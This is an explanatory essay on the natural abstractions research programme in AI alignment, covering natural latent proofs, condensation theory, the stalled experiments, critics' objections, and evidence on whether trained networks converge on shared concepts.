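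That August they announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which claimed that redrawing a latent using only X₂ increases its redundancy error at most ninefold. In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that this claim was false. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a similar claim for a different measure of error, but wasn't sure it was the right measure. A commenter guessed that the original claim failed because the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives little weight to cases that are rare in the original distribution, and redrawing can make some of those cases common.

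The 2025 paper's theorem does not depend on the faulty step. But without that step, Wentworth and Lorell could no longer connect stochastic latents, which are easier to look for in data, to the deterministic ones that the theorem needs.

Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, restored the link between stochastic and deterministic natural latents on 11 August 2026. After about a month of work with AI language models, he had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values. It shows that if the three errors of a stochastic natural latent add up to ε, there is a deterministic one whose errors add up to at most C·ε, where C is the same for every distribution. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, which work reported in the comments reduced to 698 and then 96. Another contributor extended the result to any number of observables,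 with a bound that depends on that number. Someone who had independently written a formal version of the conjecture, without AI, confirmed that the proof establishes it. The result is therefore very probably correct, although Lorell declined to write the argument out in prose and at first did not know why the problem was so hard.

With C = 96, the theorem is for now useful only when the stochastic errors are thousandths of a bit. The coin's bias has stochastic errors of 0, ½ and ½, which add up to one bit, so the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total below 96 bits. A variable that never changes would already achieve 3.9. The best row of the table, with 15 intervals, has a total of 1.3, so the conversion adds little error here. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is near 2, and a contributor has a proof that it is at least 1.948.

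A commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only a limited increase in redundancy error. Another commenter disproved it with a counterexample from the AI model Claude, which uses the cards whose colours match nine times in ten. A stochastic latent that gives the first card's colour 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank explains 1% of the correlation with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so to explain any of the correlation it must always carry some information, which gives it a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much.

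### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) approaches the same problem through the effort of storing and looking up information. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wrote in a review, *Condensation* (2025), that the theory's goals and methods resemble those of natural latents, since both are meant to explain how a mind should choose its latent variables. He contrasts Eisenstat's theory with Claude Shannon's information theory, which covers how to encode information when all of it must be encoded, whereas Eisenstat considers someone who will need only some of it at a time.

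In the example of the two cards with matching colours and independent arrows, someone will ask for a full description of one card, and we must write our notes before we know which.

| How the notes are organised | Bits stored | Bits read to answer a question |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed file for both cards | 3 | 3 |
| A separate file for each card | 4 | 2 |
| One note for the colour and one for each arrow | 3 | 2 |

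The last arrangement is best on both counts, and it has a separate note for the colour, which is the natural latent. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes ordinary compression as mashing all the information together and condensation as sorting it into droplets, so that answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

Eisenstat's main result, which *Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls the objectivity theorem, is about agreement between such arrangements. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) describes it roughly as the claim that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. Like Wentworth and Lorell's result, it is about convergence, but it requires both agents to organise their information efficiently. In Wentworth and Lorell's result, Alice's guarantee depends on her own latent being natural, while Bob's latent can contain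 any amount of unnecessary information.

Condensation also gives an answer when there is no natural latent. Suppose that, of three cards, the first two always match in colour and the last two always match in shape. A variable that makes all three cards independent must include both the colour and the shape, but the first card does not reveal the shape and the third does not reveal the colour. The three cards together therefore have no natural latent, and one has to treat the pairs separately. In Eisenstat's framework, each note belongs to the group of variables it is needed to describe, so the colour belongs to the first two cards and the shape to the last two. Most concepts apply to some things and not others, so they fit this scheme more easily.

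Like natural latents, condensation starts from a given list of variables. If we cut each card in half and treated the halves as separate variables, the efficient notes might be different.

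## What became of the three planned experiments

Wentworth ended the progress report by saying he was "very close to the first big milestone", a program that would take in a low-level simulation and output its natural abstractions. The planned experiments needed such a program, or at least the calculations inside it. By the end of 2025 he had not announced one or reported carrying out any of the three experiments as he had proposed them. He had tried several smaller things, and other researchers had collected relevant evidence for their own reasons.

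### The program that was nearly ready

Three months after the report, Wentworth said he hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of 2022. In *The Plan 2022 Update*, his review of that year's work, he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". He had tried two small experiments and written up neither. In one, he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of simple cells, and basically failed. In the other, he looked for what he called "local" natural abstractions inside a network that generates images, and this worked quite well.

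Wentworth blamed the delay partly on accepting nearly every conference and workshop invitation in the first half of the year and spending much of his time training new researchers. He also said that theory was again the bottleneck, because an experiment takes him a couple of weeks at most and a round of theory takes much longer. Theory had moved faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He acknowledged that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

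His next planned step was to write the algorithms implied by the maximum-entropy version of his formula, which he believed he had proved. By March 2023, before he had written them, he knew the proof was wrong. This ruled out the most direct way to turn the 2021 formula into a program.

Wentworth had named the missing program a pragmascope in August 2022, from the Greek *pragma*, a thing or object, and developed his earlier comparison with a thermometer. A thermometer is useful because when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms, whatever they are made of, so one number per object predicts which way heat will flow. If heat always flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green and from green to red, no single number per object could predict the direction. A pragmascope needs a similar regularity, and Wentworth's candidate was convergence, the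 claim that many kinds of mind use subsets of the same summaries.

The 2021 program was supposed to analyse a simulation, whereas the pragmascope would analyse a trained network, perhaps together with its environment, and output the summaries the network uses. Those could then be compared with the output for another network from the same environment. Wentworth considered the core theory 80% finished, but he did not yet know what kind of data structure the output should be. He expected early work to put that question aside and translate one network's internal concepts into another's.

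The longest attempt to build something began in late 2023, after natural latents had given the theory a way to handle approximation. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside an existing image generator and let users edit them, hoping that the edits would change things people recognise, for example by moving one person's head. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step because they thought even a failure would be informative. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little that they later called the project a major mistake.

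A reader asked how this fitted with the success of 2022. Wentworth answered that the earlier network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that the two results were about equally good. His 2022 judgement that the method "worked quite well" required only that an edit move something in some natural way, a low bar he had not stated at the time.

In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth suggests that natural latents may be the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and describes the search for the next one as wide open. One of the gaps he lists is high-level laws, which the 2021 program would have needed. For a resistor, the theory might identify voltage, current and resistance as the relevant variables, but it would not supply V = IR.

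The other gap is in the low-level details. A natural latent summarises the information that distant parts of a chair give about a cubic millimetre of its wood, but the state of that cubic millimetre also depends on the wood immediately around it. To generate a realistic cubic millimetre, a program would first have to choose realistic values for that surrounding shell, and Wentworth does not know how to do this either. The 2021 formula was meant to describe the distribution of those values.

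### How others judged the project

The progress report's reviewer advised most people to wait for the final report, "be it positive or negative". In the following years, Wentworth published annual plans instead.

In March 2023, Lang, Chan and Jenner called the delay in testing worrying. They noted in *Natural Abstractions* that in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major empirical test, although he had developed the theory in order to test the hypothesis, which he regards as mostly an empirical claim. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, were already making progress on convergence. The reviewers could not tell whether the theory was much closer to a test than at the start.

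The reviewers also criticised Wentworth for leaving work to others. In his post on redundant information, he had written that he would mostly ignore certain mathematical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up later, but none had. The Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers gave them their first full formal treatment.

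Wentworth replied that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, and that producing a defensible proof could wait until he had all the pieces. He ran experiments only when they would tell him something he needed to know. He said he had many bits of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form that outsiders could assess. He was still working out the details, where it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. He said he had run some simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, based on information at a distance.

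This is a reasonable account of how a researcher might spend his time, but it does little to support the hypothesis, because only Wentworth can assess the evidence. One reviewer agreed that academics often waste effort on making papers hard to attack, but pointed to an opposite failure, in which people think constantly about important problems and never get a concrete result that anyone can use.

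One of the three reviewers later still stood by the critique and regretted not stating the overall disagreement more plainly. The reviewer considered Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than the state of the work justified. The reviewer also thought that people now discussed natural abstractions much less, and guessed at several reasons: Wentworth was writing less about them, he had stopped mentoring in a training programme that introduced many newcomers to his ideas, and other kinds of AI safety research had grown quickly. A survey entry also titled *Natural Abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full time.

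Readers of the 2025 plan questioned its method. One compared it to a habit Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle, jumping from a few examples to a general theory. He thought that natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", and that a better theory would come from studying particular words in detail. Another reader thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for useful technologies. Both objections would be much weaker if a program based on the theory found recognisable objects in a simulation it had not seen before, so the lack of such a program bears on whether the method works as well as on the schedule.

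### Abstractability: a world of cells and a fluid

The project's only detailed measurements of how many numbers a distant observer needs still come from the random linear network. Wentworth has written about the Game of Life attempt, but he gives neither its design nor any figures.

The Game of Life is played on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead. People who watch the grid soon start to name the patterns they see. The best known is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An algorithm for finding abstractions should find gliders without help.

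Suppose a 100 by 100 grid is empty except for one glider. The glider can be in about 98 × 98 positions and take any of 16 forms, one for each combination of four directions of travel and four stages in its cycle. About 17 bits are then enough to describe the whole grid, instead of one bit for each of its 10,000 cells, and a distant observer could use only those 17 bits.

The method from the linear network would be poorly suited to extracting patterns such as gliders because it can produce only weighted sums of cells. A weighted sum that gives a full score to one glider in one place also gives a partial score to every other pattern that overlaps with it. Recognising the glider takes a rule that requires all five cells at once. Wentworth's theory was meant to find such rules, and he did not say where the attempt broke down.

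Simulating fluids would have been a more demanding test, and its success could have been measured without relying on anyone's intuitions. A fluid simulation cannot track every small eddy, so engineers decide by hand which statistics of the small eddies matter for the large ones, and write separate code for different scales. A working theory of abstraction should choose those statistics automatically. Wentworth thought an ideal simulator of this kind would make all existing ones obsolete by giving more accuracy for the same amount of computing.

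Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks on fluids in 2024, while also working on the meanings of words. In August, in *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, they worried that the two projects were not informing each other enough, since both aimed to find higher-level natural data structures. At the end of the year Wentworth reported that the fluids project had not yielded anything notable. A few weeks is little time for such a hard problem, so the failure is only weak evidence against abstractability. But the evidence for it still comes mainly from the same sources as in 2021, a random network and physicists' long experience with systems such as gases.

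### Human-compatibility: whose summaries?

The planned test of human-compatibility was to simulate something like a chair and check whether the summaries described the chair's position and shape. Instead of running such a test, people have argued at length about whether a summary can be natural at all, or whether it depends on who is looking and why.

The argument started in the comments on the progress report, where one reader pointed out that Wentworth would create both the simulated environment and the "perceiver" that finds abstractions in it, using mathematics that people developed for their own use. The reader asked how anyone could tell, if the output looked human, whether this came from the world or from Wentworth.

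Wentworth answered that most of his key results do not explicitly involve an observer. He regarded information at a distance as a property of the universe, like conservation of energy. Someone has to write down the equations, but energy is also conserved in places no human will ever see. If aliens did physics very differently, their physics would either be equivalent to ours or make wrong predictions, except at the very large and very small scales where ours is incomplete. He even expected some of the internal structure of their physics to match ours, because the aliens would face the same limits on computation.

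The comparison supports abstractability better than human-compatibility. Energy was conserved throughout human history, but physicists only worked out the general law in the nineteenth century, after much effort. A summary can therefore be natural in Wentworth's sense without being part of everyday thought. Another reader of the report made nearly the same objection. He argued that if human concepts were the natural ones, science would take little effort, because people would already have the concepts that scientists look for. He suggested the weaker claim that some natural abstractions are compatible with human thinking. Wentworth makes a similar claim elsewhere, that minds use subsets of one common set of abstractions.

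In a conversation with Wentworth, published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Martín Soto (2024) asked whether natural summaries depend on the observer's goals. Pressure is useful to someone inflating a tyre, but Soto asked whether a different summary would be natural for an observer who only wants to know how fast one particular molecule in the tyre will be moving a second from now.

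Wentworth had already discussed a similar case in the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, where he quoted Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, on predicting the velocity of "particle #57" in a gas. An omniscient being could calculate it, but anyone with substantially less knowledge or computing power, including a superintelligence, can do no better than the standard velocity distribution for a gas with the same average energy.

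By a rough calculation, the details become useless within about a billionth of a second. In ordinary air, a molecule about 0.4 nanometres wide travels about 70 nanometres between collisions. By the billiard-ball formula, each collision multiplies an error in its path by around 180. An error of 10⁻²⁵ metres, which is ten billion times smaller than an atomic nucleus, grows larger than the molecule after seven collisions. After that, an observer who cares about particle 57 has to rely on the temperature of the gas.

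A gas is the best case for Wentworth's hypothesis, however, because so much happens in it so fast. A woodworm in a chair leg can use details of the grain that a person across the room will never notice, and those details last for decades. At short distances and over ordinary periods, much more information is available than any observer needs, so an observer's goals have more influence on what it keeps.

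### The pixel game

The most systematic version of the objection is *Abstractions are not Natural*, from November 2024. It argues that when minds share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the minds are similar, and that the world has little to do with it. The post looks for pairs of systems that fail to share an abstraction and considers whether a supporter of the hypothesis would accept each pair as a counterexample.

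A system with a colour camera may form a concept of blue that an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera lacks. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have almost no contact with the outside world, presumably have no concept of a laptop. A tarantula would not understand what Bulgaria is even if it were exposed to information about the country. Supporters would attribute these missing concepts to differences in senses, surroundings or mental capacities, so the post adds each of these to a list of what two minds must share for the hypothesis to apply to them.

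A small game illustrates why goals are on the list. The board has 6 × 6 pixels, each randomly set to black or white. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. One system scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each black pixel in the central 4 × 4 square and each white pixel in the rim around it. Both have to use short programs, so neither can list what to do for every pixel. The first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim".

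Counting the pixels shows how little these concepts have to do with each other:

| | Middle square | Outer rim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Bottom half | 8 | 10 | 18 |

A pixel in the top half is exactly as likely to be in the middle square as one in the bottom half, so knowing how the first system classifies a pixel gives zero bits of information about how the second classifies it. The post concludes that if minds must have the same goals as well as the same senses, surroundings and limitations, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

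Wentworth accepted only the condition about surroundings. He thought different senses mattered less as minds became more capable, noting that humans cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves but now find all of them useful concepts. He disagreed completely about limitations and goals. He wrote that if systems with general-purpose abilities but different pressures and goals failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

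His argument is that a mind has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. It could avoid them by simulating everything down to the quantum level, but this would take an exponential amount of computation. It could also use bad abstractions and be wrong. Less capable systems, and systems built for narrow tasks, may each use only a few natural abstractions, so two of them may have little in common. But the hypothesis still predicts that they draw on the same discrete set.

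The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it seems because the players are narrow and the board starts out random, so no pixel gives any information about any other. Under Wentworth's definition, such a board has no information at a distance and no natural abstractions to converge on. A commenter made the related point that "top half" and "middle square" come from the scoring rules, not the board. If the two systems played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict what the other would do.

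But the game does work as an objection to human-compatibility. People have many concepts like "top half" that exist because of a rule or purpose and could easily have been different, and Wentworth's argument covers these much less well than it covers concepts like "tree". For example, someone who wants to predict a football match has to learn the concept "offside", but only because other people already use it.

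His requirement of general-purpose ability also makes the hypothesis hard to refute in practice. When two systems do not converge, a supporter can always answer that they were not capable enough, and Wentworth gives no threshold. Discreteness is easier to test. If networks with slightly different goals formed slightly different versions of a concept, in a smooth series, this would count against the hypothesis even if the networks were fairly weak. In the discussion that led to the post, Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, suggested measuring something similar, on the idea that small changes to a system's goals should change its abstractions only a little, and large changes to the abstractions should require enormous changes to the goals. The post describes this as promising but reports no known work on it.

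### Coordinates and edge cases

Observers can also differ in how they describe a system. Lang, Chan and Jenner give the example of two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Each position reveals the sign, so the system stores that bit twice, which makes it redundant. A physicist can equally well describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass still reveals the sign but the distance does not, so the bit is no longer redundant, even though the particles have not changed.

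Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. For instance, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space, and nothing in a mind's experience would present the patches mixed in this way. A reviewer was not convinced, because the centre of mass of many particles mixes all of their positions, yet is perfectly ordinary to use. Wentworth's answer probably rules out most of the strange descriptions a mathematician could invent, but it does not yet show how to choose between two sensible ones.

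Other readers doubted that human and machine concepts would match closely enough in the cases that matter. One accepted that a machine would learn "tree", but worried that its safety might depend on whether a palm is a tree. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things. In his view, the natural abstraction is a summary of the cluster, such as its centre and spread, while a definition tries, often unsuccessfully, to draw a line around it. The reader replied that the summary would still vary a little with the training data, so slightly different training could change how a machine acted on a borderline case. He suspected that most of the danger was in such cases.

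A reader of the 2025 plan thought that love, humour and probably consciousness might be natural concepts for humans and much less so for machines, because they depend on how a particular kind of mind works. These concepts also matter most for what people value, so the chair experiment would not have addressed this worry even if it had succeeded.

### Convergence: what trained networks have in common

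For convergence, Wentworth planned to train a system in an environment with known abstractions and then look for matching structures inside it. An experimenter could run a tiny version with the row of coloured cells, training networks of several designs to predict the tenth cell after the starting one and checking what information they keep. The starting cell's colour provides one bit of information about the tenth cell, and its arrow adds only 0.008 bits, so the hypothesis predicts that every network with limited capacity will keep the colour and drop the arrow. If the task is instead to predict the next cell, the arrow adds 0.531 bits and a good network will keep it.

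Because the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand, the test can detect when two networks agree with each other but are both wrong by the theory's standards. For example, both might keep an arrow that doesn't help with anything far away. Comparing networks in an environment nobody has analysed could not detect this.

Researchers who compare networks usually have no known answer to check their results against, and by 2023 those results were mixed. *Natural Abstractions* collects evidence for convergence, including image-recognition networks that develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of very different sizes also develop components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Researchers can often align the internal representations of two networks,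 which suggests that both have learned some of the same features.

There are also clear failures of convergence. A 2014 study found that some features in one network have no counterpart in another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as rotations. Different networks learned different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

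The last result is awkward for Wentworth because the tasks were simple and the networks nearly identical. He could answer that the networks were narrow, so each could do the tasks with a different subset of the same discrete set of representations. That would fit if the possible representations were few and known in advance, but it would not explain why nearly identical networks learn different ones.

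Brains show a similar mixture. Animals as different as flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques have neurons that respond only to edges at a particular angle. These neurons are arranged in a pinwheel pattern in some brains but not in others. This suggests that broad principles recur while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and way of life.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made a bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as networks get larger and better, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language networks, then checked how often an item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Larger language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the best score was about 0.16 out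 of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

A score like this is hard to relate to Wentworth's claim, which is about information. Suppose two networks each record two facts about every object, its size and its brightness, but one network stretches the size scale tenfold and the other stretches the brightness scale tenfold. Each network's record can be calculated from the other's, so in Wentworth's terms they have learned the same thing. But if the objects are spread evenly over both features, the two networks will agree on only about 13% of nearest neighbours. So two networks can score low even when they hold the same information, and a rise in the score may partly reflect networks weighting features more similarly.

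High scores have a different problem, which is that people chose the data. For this reason, Wentworth thinks researchers should study image generators rather than language models. Text already describes the world in high-level human concepts. A language model that learns "dog" has learned how people use a word, and getting from there to physical dogs is a separate, complicated problem. A critic found this preference strange because text is clean and maps easily onto concepts people understand, while an image is a messy grid of pixels. Wentworth replied that the step from pixels to "that is a chair" may be the main thing to explain, and that starting from text skips it.

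Images are better evidence for convergence than text, but photographs are not neutral either, because people decide what to photograph and usually put a recognisable object in the middle. The reviewers mention the chess program AlphaZero, which avoids this problem. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and researchers still found human chess concepts inside it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the planned experiment, because the environment is a complete, simple simulation and the network had no access to human ideas. But no theory of abstraction had calculated beforehand which concepts the rules of chess make natural. The researchers looked for concepts that chess players already had, so they would have missed any others that AlphaZero used.

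Other critics thought Wentworth had neglected the process of learning. When he introduced the pragmascope, a reader argued that his theory had a major gap because it did not show that minds need his kind of abstraction to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Wentworth answered that this was the wrong question, because something can be easy to learn without being what most minds end up learning. He thought the right question was whether a wide variety of minds have a practical reason to use natural abstractions. He admitted that nobody had definitively answered it, and expected the pragmascope to do so by experiment. The reader then asked how to state that question rigorously for a particular learning system. Wentworth has no test to offer in reply without the pragmascope.

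A reader of the 2025 plan gave a reason why the way systems learn could limit convergence. Real networks improve by small steps, each of which has to help a little. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, a network can find it only by luck, and the reader estimated that the time needed grows like e^(1000c) for some constant c. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the time grows only like e^(50c). For c = 0.1, that is about 10⁴³ steps in the first case and about 150 in the second. He stressed that he had not worked this out properly. If he is right, some summaries could be ideal for prediction but out of reach for every system that learns this way, and systems that learn in different ways might settle on different summaries.

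In the 2025 plan, Wentworth divides the work into a "territory-first" and a "mind-first" approach. The territory-first approach looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries uniquely suitable, as chaos does for a gas. This had been his main focus until then. The mind-first approach starts by training networks of several designs on images or video of real physical systems. Researchers would then look for what the networks represent in common and use it to discover which abstractions exist in the world. Wentworth describes this approach as much less developed.

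This reverses the logic of the 2021 experiment, which started from known abstractions and asked whether a network had learned them. Reading the world's abstractions off a network assumes that networks learn them. Comparing several network designs partly tests that assumption, since disagreement between them would count against it. If they agreed, researchers would still need to calculate at least a few abstractions independently, to rule out that the networks agreed only because they shared a training method or a set of photographs. The 2021 program was supposed to provide that calculation.
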